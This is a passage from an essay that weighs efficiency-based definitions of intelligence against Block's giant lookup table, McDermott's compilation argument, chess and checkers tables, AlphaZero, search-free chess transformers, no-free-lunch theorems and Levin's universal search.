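Shieber's relay program scores well only if one ignores the judges who do its thinking, and something similar may be true of Block's table. If memory didn't count, the only time and energy the table used each time it acted would go to the 50 or so comparisons it makes per reply. But somebody had to think up the replies. A supporter of an efficiency-based definition could also count all the resources used before the system acts, and hope that this lowers the table's score.

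Programmers often do more work building a program so that it needs less computation when it runs. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), an essay about giant lookup tables, Yudkowsky describes a program that multiplies whole numbers from 1 to 100. It can compute each product on request or look it up in a table of all 10,000 products computed beforehand. A table is worthwhile if the function has few possible inputs and the program will use it often, or if computing power is plentiful beforehand and scarce later. Conversation has far too many possible inputs. Block's programmers must write about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies for an hour's conversation, and the machine uses 50 of them. If every reply takes the same effort, the table saves effort over a person answering live only after about 2 × 10⁷⁴⁸ conversations.

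Counting the work of making the table therefore lowers its score enormously, because the programmers worked hard. But Block's objection is that the machine copies out their replies, which would still be true if they had finished the job in an afternoon.

### Echoes of somebody else's intelligence

Block objects that all the intelligence the machine exhibits "is that of its programmers". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer, whom he calls Jones, thought of that pun and put it at that exact point in the conversation, so Jones's colleagues would be right to call Jones clever.

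Block denies that the same is true of every machine that intelligent people design. Jones supplied a particular pun rather than an ability to make puns. If designers instead give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did a great deal to produce it.

In another of Block's examples, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are really playing each other, and he is certain to score one point across the two games. Spectators would think him a genius until they learned his method, which he got from a comic book. Block adds that, according to the philosopher Georges Rey, the story is true. He concludes that a performance is misleading evidence of intelligence to the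 degree that it merely echoes the intelligence of another system.

A two-way radio also gives sensible replies if there is a sensible person at the other end. Block thinks his machine differs importantly from a radio because the programmers who thought up its replies never hear the judge. Their influence ended when they finished the tape. The machine therefore has a real capacity to reply sensibly, which the radio lacks, so it counts against a definition based on that capacity. A person with a photographic memory could acquire the same capacity by memorizing scripts from a team of brilliant philosophers.

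An efficiency-based definition that counts borrowed thinking as part of a system's effort still doesn't handle echoes like the chess player very well. If we add the grandmasters' mental effort to his own, he gets roughly a grandmaster's score, which is far too high for somebody who contributed nothing. The mistake is crediting him with the achievement, and counting more effort doesn't correct it.

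### A table that nobody wrote

Block warns in a footnote that the table's underlying fault is not that it echoes its programmers' intelligence. A table that came about by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would seem intelligent only by coincidence. It would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary kind.

A table filled by accident is awkward for an efficiency-based definition because it has no author whose work could be counted. The definition can still count the table's memory against it. If memory is ignored, only the improbability of the accident is left to count. At 10 bits per sensible reply, as before, the improbability of a random process filling all 10⁷⁵⁰ places with sensible replies is about 10⁷⁵¹ bits.

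But improbability is not a resource, and Yudkowsky's formula counts it as achievement. If we treat the accident as the table's maker, it achieved 10⁷⁵¹ bits in a single draw, which would make it by far the most efficient optimizer ever. A defender can avoid this absurd result by scoring a process on its average over many attempts. A random draw averages only about 1.4 bits, since half of all draws land in the worse half of the possibilities. This correction seems sensible, but it changes only the maker's score, and the table still replies after 50 comparisons.

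Yudkowsky thinks a philosopher should not stipulate such a table without saying where it came from. *GAZP vs. GLUT* is about consciousness, but the demand applies equally well to intelligence. He compares it to a game the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father, tracing a toy's motion back to its spring, the boy who wound it, the boy's food and finally the sun. Yudkowsky would trace a table's improbably good conversation back to its source in the same way.

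The obvious source of the table's entries is a description of a human brain, which somebody used to compute them. The table would then be like a mobile phone, which can talk philosophy because there is a person on the line. If the philosopher who proposed the table says instead that it is random, Yudkowsky imagines an immense bin of random tables, nearly all of them gibberish, and asks what picked out this one. Anything that could recognize a humanlike table would probably have a mind itself, so a mind would still be involved, one step further back. If the philosopher insists that the choice was pure luck, Yudkowsky says that the improbability now comes from the philosopher, who specified the thought experiment.

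That last move explains why we are discussing this table and not one full of gibberish, but not what the table is like. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he ends by conceding that a table produced by genuine chance would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Block makes the corresponding claim about intelligence in his footnote. Asking where a table came from is a good way to find the intelligence behind any table we might actually come across, but no intelligence produced the lucky table, so we have to judge it by how it works.

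### McDermott's route from a mind to a table

Block and Yudkowsky both assume that retrieval by itself is mindless, but McDermott argues that a lookup table could be a thinking program in an unusual form. He begins with three ground rules.

The table must be exhaustive, because clever ways of shrinking it turn it into a different kind of program.

McDermott argues that nobody may fill the table by thinking up the replies. He asks us to imagine an actor who poses as Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live, which would obviously be cheating. Suppose we instead hire 10³⁶⁷ actors, one for each message the judge might send. Each records a reply in advance, and the machine plays the one that matches the judge's message. McDermott thinks this is the same cheat with a short delay. With 10⁷³⁴ actors, the recordings can stay two messages ahead of the judge, and with enough actors they can cover the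 whole hour. He sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough to make this legitimate, so he rules out the table as Block described it. He allows a table filled by accident, though he considers it preposterously unlikely. He notes that the same sort of luck could produce a table that composes symphonies in the style of Mozart, or one that settles every mathematical conjecture of interest to humanity.

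The remaining rule is that we must leave open the possibility that a computer program could accurately model a human mind, apart from conscious experience. If no program could, no computer could pass Turing's test by thinking, and there would be little to argue about.

Suppose, then, that a program models Aunt Bertha. It repeats a loop in which it reads the judge's message, works out a reply using its stored beliefs, and updates those beliefs. McDermott shows how a compiler, a program that translates other programs and often speeds them up, could turn this one into a table without changing anything it types. In outline, the compiler would do the following:

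1. Add a countdown to the loop, so that it must end within the hour.
2. Make a separate copy of the code that works out replies for each of the 10³⁶⁷ messages the judge might send.
3. Within each copy, where the message and the current beliefs are now fixed, work out the reply and the new beliefs in advance. Replace the code with an instruction to print that reply. If the program would have used random numbers, draw them now.
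4. Add the next turn of the loop to each branch and treat it in the same way, until every branch has run out of time.
5. Flatten the branches into one long list of tests, each of which checks whether the judge's messages so far match a particular sequence and, if they do, prints the corresponding reply.

This list is equivalent to Block's table, and it no longer contains Aunt Bertha's beliefs. The original program stored the fact that her husband's name was Herb and looked it up when needed. In the final version, "Herb" appears in every branch where the judge asks for the name, and there is no separate record of the fact.

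McDermott compares this with loop unrolling, a routine technique in which a compiler writes out the body of a loop several times so that the computer performs fewer tests. The program becomes longer, but nobody would say it had become a different sort of thing. He asks at which step the model of Aunt Bertha stops being intelligent and finds no plausible answer. He concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table, which merely has a shorter lifespan.

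He thinks people resist this conclusion because they picture a clerk looking things up and compare the clerk with Aunt Bertha, when they should compare her with the whole table. If the judge has set three arithmetic problems, the table can be in a state that corresponds to remembering them, but not in one that corresponds to remembering having looked up the answers, just as people don't remember sending signals from one part of their brain to another.

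### What the transformation preserves

Each of McDermott's steps preserves behaviour, because a compiler is correct if the new program types whatever the old one would have typed. Block and the behaviourists disagree about whether the steps also preserve intelligence, and a proof about behaviour can't settle that disagreement.

Intelligence may well disappear when the compiler works out the replies in advance, because the program then stores the results of reasoning and no longer reasons. Copying the code into separate branches doesn't have this effect. The compiler could work out the replies one branch at a time, and halfway through, the program would reason about some remarks and retrieve its replies to the rest. This makes the loss gradual, which would explain why McDermott can't find a sharp boundary even if intelligence was lost.

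McDermott considers the objection that his steps replace thoughts with mere dispositions to behave. Philosophers rejected behaviourism largely because nobody could translate a belief into a list of dispositions without mentioning other beliefs and desires. McDermott replies that a complete list is possible here, since only finitely many things can happen in the hour. He is right that the list would let us predict everything the table types, but someone could have a complete list of what a thermostat will do without thinking it has beliefs.

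Working out the replies in advance also seems to break McDermott's own rule against recorded thinking. To find out what Aunt Bertha would say, the compiler has to carry out the model's reasoning on each possible message. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", which is true of the compiler's rules but not obviously true of the code it is evaluating. If running the model amounts to thinking, compilation includes thinking through every possible conversation, and the table is a recording of that thinking, much like the actors' recordings. If it doesn't, the table can't have got any intelligence from the model. McDermott might answer that simplifying a program is different from running it, but there seems to be little difference when every input is fixed. Yudkowsky remarks in passing that computing such a table from a brain would create an immense number of people. Block had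 already said that it would make no essential difference if the programmers worked out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological theory of her.

I think another of McDermott's arguments holds up better. Any computer that runs for only an hour passes through a finite number of states, so one could draw all of its possible conversations as a tree like Block's. He estimates that keeping track of the current position in the tree takes only about 50,000 bits, or roughly six kilobytes. The difficulty is that, for an arbitrary tree, the circuitry needed to get from one position to the next grows exponentially with the number of bits. If a thinking program produced the tree, however, that program can do the same job with much less circuitry. A machine whose conversations form an enormous tree may therefore be working out its replies or storing each one separately, and we can't tell which from the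 tree alone.

A small example shows how the transformation affects efficiency. Suppose the judge speaks three times and has ten possible remarks each time, and the model performs a million operations per reply. There are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 places where it might have to reply. If the compiler does all the copying first, the program contains 1,110 copies of the code and still performs a million operations per reply. Its score for memory falls about a thousandfold, although its reasoning is unchanged. Working out all the replies in advance then takes 1.11 billion operations. After that, a conversation needs about 12 comparisons instead of 3 million operations, so the table saves as many operations as it took to make after about 370 conversations. This step removes the reasoning but raises the score for processing about 250,000-fold.

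Flattening the branches can sharply lower the score again. If the machine must search the list in order, it may need up to 1,000 tests to find its third reply, and on McDermott's figures up to 10⁷³⁴ to find its second. Adding an index would restore the speed. The judge reads the same replies throughout. If McDermott is right, the program's intelligence also stays the same while its efficiency changes by hundreds of orders of magnitude, whereas Block's view implies that its intelligence disappears at a step that makes it faster. Chollet's formula gives the finished table a score close to zero. It would score the model higher, because the model could still learn a game that the judge had just invented.

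### Whether the machine's behaviour is at fault

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent but rejects Block's explanation. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the fault is in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. He compares the machine to a man who courts a woman with romantic poetry that someone else whispers to him. We can see that the eloquence isn't the man's without knowing anything about his brain. Ben-Yami takes from Wittgenstein the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

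This view depends on a broad notion of behaviour, in which answering a question and reciting an answer are different acts even if the words are identical. That is a reasonable way to talk about people, and it works well for the chess player and the radio. But Block's paper already contains a possible reply. Block insists that the machine does the responding, because the programmers never hear the judge, whereas the person whispering can hear the woman.

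The accidental table is a harder case for Ben-Yami, because nobody ever whispered answers to it, so it can't be faulted for reciting other people's words. He could say that its sentences aren't speech because nobody meant anything by them, but then its intelligence would depend on its history rather than on its behaviour or processing. Michael Pelczar would avoid the problem by giving up the assumption that such machines are unintelligent. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, he argues that an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's is enough for an intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it. On a natural reading, even an accidental table would qualify if it covered everything that a brain can respond to.

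### Charging the product, the maker or both

If we count only the resources the finished table uses, every copy of the table gets the same score regardless of who or what made it, which agrees with Block's footnote. But the score still depends on how heavily we weight memory, not on how the machine replies.

Counting only the maker's work gives the programmers a score of about 10 bits per reply, since they write 10⁷⁵⁰ replies worth about 10 bits each. Any of them would have achieved the same by answering the judge live. This assesses the programmers fairly and rightly credits Jones with the pun. But it doesn't assess the table itself, and it can't be applied to the accidental table, which has no maker.

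Counting both the work of filling the table and the work of using it gives Block's table a very low score unless it is used an astronomical number of times, even if memory isn't counted. The same policy would count evolution against a human brain and training against a neural network, but few people would call someone less intelligent because their ancestors took a long time to evolve. Yudkowsky's alternative measures how much design work it would take to match a system's performance with equal or fewer resources. If memory isn't counted, matching the table at 50 comparisons per reply would mean writing another table like it, so this measure would probably rank the table too high, above any human being.

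The resources used to make a table also can't explain Block's judgment about the accidental table. If we count the resources used by both the maker and the product, but don't count memory, a machine whose table was written by programmers and an identical machine whose table arose by accident get completely different scores.

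## Lookup tables and search in board games

A lookup table for noughts and crosses is easy to build, unlike Block's table for conversation, which nobody could build. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, positions, and many can never arise in a game. A table with a good move for each position fits into ten kilobytes. A home computer can fill it in well under a second, and a player who follows it never loses.

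Dividing optimization power by resources gives this small table an excellent score whichever resources one counts, because it takes up hardly any memory, retrieves one entry per move and took almost no work to make. But it only copies out ready-made answers, which was Block's complaint about the conversational table. If both tables are unintelligent for the same reason, that reason can't be the conversational table's size.

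Yudkowsky's definition still excludes the small table, because the table can only play noughts and crosses. But a thousand small tables for a thousand small tasks could be combined under one index. The combined system would need perhaps ten megabytes and would cover many domains, but it would be no more intelligent than the separate tables. A defender would probably answer that a cross-domain system has to cope with tasks its designers did not prepare for. That seems right, but it makes the definition depend more on generalization and less on efficiency, as Chollet's already did.

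### Replacing a table with a procedure

A complete table soon becomes impossible for slightly larger tasks, but a short procedure may do the same job. The computer scientist Hector Levesque illustrates this with addition in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He was answering John Searle, who imagined himself replying to messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions, without understanding a word. Levesque chose addition because everybody can see what a book of instructions for adding would have to contain.

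Levesque imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room and receiving lists of twenty 10-digit numbers. He first considers giving the person a book in which the first number on the list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and so on to the twentieth, where the total is printed. The person would always give the right answer without adding anything. But the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. A partial book with 10²⁰ entries would cover only one list in 10¹⁸⁰.

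Levesque's second book is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a 10-by-10 table of the sums of single digits, and procedures for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. He claims that a person who memorizes this book has learned to add, whether or not they realize it.

He also describes books between these two, and together they show how memory can replace work. The pamphlet has 100 entries, and its procedures require 600 lookups per list. A version that handles two columns at once has 10,000 entries and requires 300 lookups. A table of the sums of all pairs of 10-digit numbers has 10²⁰ entries. With it, 20 lookups produce the last ten digits of the total, and a few more steps produce the rest. The impossible book requires only one lookup. Moving from the pamphlet to the two-column version therefore halves the lookups but makes the table a hundred times larger.

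Levesque counts all the versions between the pamphlet and the impossible book as addition, whatever the size of the table, because they take the numbers apart, combine the pieces and would work for longer lists with little change. But if the task were only to add two 10-digit numbers, the table with 10²⁰ entries would supply the answer in a single step, and he would no longer call that adding.

Levesque still uses resource limits, but as evidence of how a system produces its answers. Since no table could hold all the totals, anything that reliably produces them must be working them out. This is a more modest use of resources than defining intelligence by them, and it resembles Shieber's use of the size of the universe. The argument also assumes that there is no method between retrieving an answer and properly working it out. Levesque asserts this for addition and finds it even more plausible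 for Chinese, but he doesn't prove it.

A better method can also save work without a larger table. Levesque mentions a way of multiplying long numbers, discovered in 1962, that takes about n^1.58 steps for n-digit numbers, compared with n² for the school method. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is roughly 57,000 steps instead of a million.

### Chess endgame tables

Nobody knows a short procedure that always finds the best move in chess, and a complete table would be too large to build, because there are somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions. Near the end of a game, though, few pieces remain, and programmers can tabulate every position those pieces could form.

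They do this by working backwards. For king and rook against king, for example, the program lists every arrangement of the three pieces and marks those that are checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats both steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program looks up their results in the smaller tables it has already finished.

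Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set of tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The discussion of the announcement on Lichess, a free chess website, gives the computing time as almost exactly five months and describes a full 8-piece set within ten years as unlikely. In February 2026, Lichess' *Op1* presented a partial 8-piece set, made with the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky, which covers "a large subset of practical 8-piece positions" and takes up 63 TiB (about 69 terabytes). Programmers are now working on a partial 9-piece set. In another forum thread, *Disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, one participant offered to host two or three petabytes of tables.

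Working backwards saves a great deal of work by using the structure of the game. In *Tablebase suggestion*, syzygy (2026) asked how long 1,000 processors would need to evaluate every position of one 8-piece endgame separately, at 10 milliseconds each. Kirill Kryukov counted 64.5 trillion legal positions in that endgame, so the processors would need about 20 years. By his count, it is only the 59th largest 8-piece endgame, and the largest has 87 trillion positions.

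This perfect knowledge adds surprisingly little to a strong program. The same discussion, *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), includes a test of 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, only one of which could consult 6-piece tables. That copy finished 1.26 Elo points ahead, with a margin of error of 1.46 points, so the tables made no measurable difference. For scale, a lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%. Presumably Stockfish's search already finds good enough moves in nearly all of these endings. If memory counts as a resource, the copy with the tables is the less efficient player, although every answer it retrieves is correct.

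### Solving checkers

Checkers, also called draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, which is too many to tabulate or to search. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, combined tabulation and search to prove that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

The researchers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions, and compressed the table into 237 gigabytes. They then searched forwards from the start of the game until each relevant line of play reached a position in the table. Captures are compulsory, so the number of pieces soon falls to ten. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Together, the table and the search covered only about one position in four million.

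The search could skip so many positions because it used alpha-beta search. Suppose the program has found one move that secures a draw. If the first reply it tries to a second move shows that this move is no better, it can skip the other replies. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead means a million positions, but alpha-beta can in the best case get the same answer from about a thousand. Such programs do not search exhaustively in the strict sense, though people often call them brute force, as Schaeffer's team does.

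Neither a lookup table nor search would have worked alone. The team estimated that storing every position would have taken about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, and that searching without a table would have required examining about 10²¹ positions even under unreasonably optimistic assumptions. Combining the two methods reduced storage by a factor of about four million and search by a factor of about ten million. A score based only on storage or only on search would not show why the combined method worked.

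Storing every line of the proof in full would have required many tens of terabytes, so the team saved only roughly the first ten million positions. If a user follows a line past the saved positions, the program searches again, which takes about two minutes.

The proof contains a strategy that never loses, but it may not show how to win if the opponent blunders. A weaker program that exploited mistakes could therefore score more points against ordinary players. The perfect player's optimization power depends on whether the desired outcome is to avoid losing or to win as often as possible.

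The project's history also provides a real version of the test in which resources become plentiful while the method stays the same. Computing the 8-piece tables took from 1989 to 1996. In 2001, it took a month on faster machines. Efficiency measured in time had risen more than eightyfold, but the tables were no more intelligent than before.

### Deep Blue, Stockfish and AlphaZero

Neither a lookup table nor a search can cover the whole game of chess, so programs have to evaluate positions where the game isn't over. They can search far ahead and evaluate each position crudely, or search less and evaluate each one well.

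Deep Blue relied mostly on the first approach. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that its 480 specially designed chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the long searches of its 1997 match against Kasparov, with a peak of 330 million. At the average speed, it examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. But its makers had also done much of the work in advance. After an earlier version with 216 chips lost to Kasparov in 1996, they more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of their own time on the evaluation function, which scores positions. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, adding some in response to specific weaknesses in the lost match.

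AlphaZero, developed by Google's research company DeepMind, searched far less. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave it only the rules and let it play against itself, starting with random moves. Its neural network estimates how promising each move is and how the game is likely to end, and its search concentrates on the lines that look best. After each game, training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search preferred and the final result. The computation done in training therefore reduces the search needed in later games.

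AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while the version of Stockfish it played examined 60 million. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so examined about a ten-thousandth as many positions. Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when given 30 times as much thinking time, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

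AlphaZero's advantage in these results depends on whether it is measured in positions or time. AlphaZero could match Stockfish while examining between 10,000 and 30,000 times fewer positions, but its advantage in time was only 10-fold to 30-fold, because running each position through a large network takes much longer than Stockfish's simpler evaluation. The time comparison is also imperfect, because AlphaZero had four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, in addition to the 44 ordinary processor cores that each program had.

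Human players examine fewer positions still. DeepMind's summary for general readers, *AlphaZero* (2018), gives figures of hundreds of positions per decision for a grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for conventional engines. According to VentureBeat, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told reporters that AlphaZero was less efficient than a grandmaster, who he thought considered about 100 positions. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so finding the single best one represents nearly 5 bits of optimization power. A grandmaster who finds it after examining 100 positions achieves about 0.05 bits per position, and Deep Blue, finding the same move in three minutes, achieves about 200 million times less.

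This ranking matches the common opinion that Kasparov played more intelligently than the machine that beat him. But it covers only what the players did during play, and leaves out Kasparov's decades of study and AlphaZero's training.

### Chess without search

A neural network can also choose moves without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Labelling the resulting 15.3 billion moves took about 8,864 days of Stockfish's time, or 24 years on a single machine. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the labels. To play, the network estimates the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

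The largest network, with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers), reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, the authors suggest that the two pools of players may not be comparable, that people resign lost games that programs would play out, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

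Ruoss and colleagues' chess network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, though only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it isn't just a lookup table. But its play wasn't entirely free of search. When the network rates several moves as certain to win, it can't identify the fastest win and may switch between plans until it loses its winning position. In its games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish check such positions and choose among the top moves.

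They also compared their network with several other players, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project built on AlphaZero's ideas. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, and the times are averages per move.

| Player | Search during play | Rating | Milliseconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, move-choosing network only | no | 2292 | 4 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | no | 2299 | 57 |
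| Leela, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 116 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 293 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms on each legal move | yes | 2711 | 1,525 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds on the position | yes | 2935 | 1,501 |

Stockfish uses almost the same time in both rows, but gains 224 points when it can choose which moves to focus on. Leela gains 566 points from search without any change to its training, but takes 27 times as long per move. Under Yudkowsky's partial ordering, Leela with search ranks above AlphaZero here, because it is both stronger and faster. It doesn't rank above Stockfish at its best, which is stronger but slower.

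Later players, both with and without search, have improved on these. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17 as the strongest engine. It still uses alpha-beta search, but a small neural network now helps it evaluate positions, so it relies on training as well as search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes networks that play without search and beat Ruoss and colleagues' networks of similar size with less computation, because their design is better suited to chess. One of them found the only drawing move in a position of a kind that the best search-based engines misjudge.

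The most recent result comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which studies BT4, another Leela network, and describes it as playing at grandmaster level from a single pass through the network. In the paper's own test, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100. This is weaker evidence, since grandmasters are normally rated 2500 or more.

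### Adding the making cost

Programs that search less at each move have usually used more computation beforehand. AlphaZero's chess training used about 5,000 TPUs for nine hours, or 45,000 TPU-hours. In its match against Stockfish, it used four TPUs and had about three hours per game, so its training took as much TPU time as about 3,750 match games.

The published figures allow a rough ranking of three players from the table: Ruoss and colleagues' network, AlphaZero with 400 simulations, and Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, the setting used to produce the network's training labels. By running time alone, the network ranks first at 57 milliseconds, AlphaZero second at 293 and Stockfish last at 1,525.

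For the making cost, assume that a second on one machine is worth a second on any other. The labels for the network took 766 million seconds. AlphaZero's training took about 162 million, if the 2018 figure also holds for the later version that Ruoss and colleagues tested. Stockfish gets a making cost of zero, which flatters it, because its programmers' years of work and the training of its own small network have no published price. The calculation also flatters the transformer, since it leaves out the 128 TPUs that trained it. If each player plays only one game of 40 moves, the ranking reverses. Stockfish needs about a minute in total, AlphaZero about five years and the network about 24. After that, the order depends on how much they play:

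| Moves played by each | Least to most time per move, including making |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 131 million | Stockfish, AlphaZero, network |
| 131 million to 522 million | AlphaZero, Stockfish, network |
| 522 million to 2.6 billion | AlphaZero, network, Stockfish |
| More than 2.6 billion | network, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

The network ranks first only after about 64 million games. As with any average that spreads upfront resources over later use, the ranking changes with the number of games even though the players stay the same. It is therefore more useful for choosing a program for a busy website than for comparing intelligence. The table also doesn't account for playing strength. The slower players are stronger, so even after billions of moves the network would use fewer resources on average but play worse.

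Leaving out the resources used to make the network creates a different problem, because the network then gets full credit for judgement that it acquired from 24 years of Stockfish's calculations. The network evaluates positions that Stockfish never labelled for it, so it isn't quite an echo in Block's sense. But Stockfish still contributed a great deal, and counting only the resources used to run the network omits that contribution.

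Scoring AlphaZero's training procedure separately from the players it produces is useful. Each trained copy plays one game and is as narrow as Deep Blue, but the training procedure is broader. With almost no adjustment, it also produced players that beat the leading programs at shogi (Japanese chess) after about 12 hours and at Go after 13 days. Counting the resources used in training makes sense here because the procedure being scored uses them itself, and the total doesn't shrink when somebody plays more games with a trained copy.

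The comparison with people then depends on which resource is measured. AlphaZero needed only nine hours to become stronger than any human player. But the version that Ruoss and colleagues tested had trained on 44 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play only 73,000. Chollet's formula would probably rank the person as the better learner, although a fair comparison would have to include what people learn from books, coaches and other players' games.

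## Exhaustive search over solutions and over programs

Chess and checkers programs examine only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, because their makers or training gave them knowledge of the game. Exhaustive search in the strict sense uses no such knowledge, and it is simple enough that we can calculate the score an efficiency-based definition would give it.

### The cost of each extra bit

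An outcome is worth k bits if only one candidate in 2ᵏ is at least as good. A search that picks candidates at random therefore needs about 2ᵏ evaluations on average to find such an outcome. Going through the candidates in order takes about half as many if only one of them will do, which makes little difference when k is large. The score is

bits per evaluation = k ÷ 2ᵏ

Each extra bit of achievement doubles the number of evaluations needed. A 10-bit target takes about 1,000 evaluations and scores about 0.01 bits per evaluation, while a 40-bit target takes about 1.1 trillion and scores about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per evaluation.

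Suppose a safe has 12 dials with ten digits each. It has a trillion combinations, so opening it is worth about 40 bits. A thief who tries every combination may need a trillion attempts. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 120 attempts, ten for each dial. If a light instead shows whether the number entered is too high or too low, the thief can halve the range each time and open the safe in 40 attempts, or one bit per attempt.

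The right combination is equally rare in all three cases, but a failed attempt rules out a different number of combinations in each. With the sound lock, a wrong number rules out only itself. With the clicking lock, a wrong digit rules out every combination that has it in that place, and with the light, one attempt rules out half of those that remain. A better search exploits this kind of structure, where the result for one candidate is evidence about others.

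Yudkowsky called Toby's task of producing 10 million identical digits hard for a searcher who is told only "yes" or "no". In the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a commenter replied that the task becomes far easier if the tester gives a graded score. If the score is the number of adjacent pairs of digits that match, the searcher can flip every digit after the first, keep the change if the score rises, then repeat this after the second digit and so on. This takes about 10 million attempts instead of roughly 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹.

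### Why no method is better on every problem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that no search method beats blind search on average across all possible problems. A problem here is a finite set of candidates, each with one of a finite number of possible scores. A search method is a rule for choosing an untried candidate based on the candidates tried so far and their scores. All methods have the same chance of producing any given series of scores, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

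To see why, suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. If you open the first box and find a 1, four arrangements remain, and each of the other boxes contains a 1 in exactly two of them. You have learned nothing about where to look next, so no rule for choosing the next box can help.

So someone looking for the highest point in a landscape does no better, on average, by climbing than by descending. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than it on others.

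Real problems are not a fair sample of all possible ones. In almost all possible landscapes the heights are random noise, while on real hills neighbouring points have similar heights. Wolpert and Macready accept this but add that the existence of structure doesn't by itself justify choosing a particular method. Somebody has to know the structure and build it into the method, which then performs well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to. Their example is the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of towns. Years of research have produced methods that suit the kinds of map that interest researchers.

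The theorems count distinct evaluations, not computing time, and do not cover methods that reject whole groups of candidates after examining partial solutions. They still cause a problem for the term "cross-domain", as Toby noticed in his exchange with Yudkowsky. If "cross-domain" meant all possible domains, equally weighted, every system would achieve the same average per evaluation, and a person would score no higher than a random search. The definition therefore has to favour some domains, and a system's score depends on which ones.

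### Levin's universal search

A method can favour some problems without being tailored to human interests by looking first for solutions that a short program can produce. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), the computer scientist Leonid Levin considered problems whose answers are quick to check but may be slow to find, such as finding a proof of limited length or a way to match up two networks. He stated that every such problem has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and a small added term.

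*Universal Search* (2003), a post on a blog about computational complexity, explains the method using the example of finding a factor of a large number. The method lists all possible programs and spends half of the computing time running the first, a quarter running the second, an eighth running the third, and so on. Whenever a program outputs a number, the method checks whether it is a factor and stops if it is. If the fastest factoring program is number i on the list, it receives 1/2ⁱ of the time, so the search takes at most 2ⁱ times as long as that program would take alone.

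The usual version gives a program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the time, so the slowdown is at most 2ˡ. This factor is constant in that it does not depend on the size of the number to be factored.

The slowdown from universal search can still be enormous. If the best program is 30 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, universal search may take about a trillion steps. If the program is 800 bits long, about 100 characters of text, the slowdown is a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴¹.

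The constants can also reverse what the guarantee means in practice. Suppose that an 800-bit program finds factors by trying every possible divisor, and that an 8,000-bit program finds them almost immediately. The longer program receives a share of time that is smaller by a factor of 2⁷²⁰⁰. Trying every divisor takes as many steps as the square root of the number, so the longer program can't finish first until the number exceeds 2¹⁴⁴⁰⁰, which has more than 4,300 decimal digits. The numbers that protect encrypted messages typically have around 600. For these, universal search would rely on the program that tries every divisor, and would take about 10²⁴¹ times longer than running that program alone.

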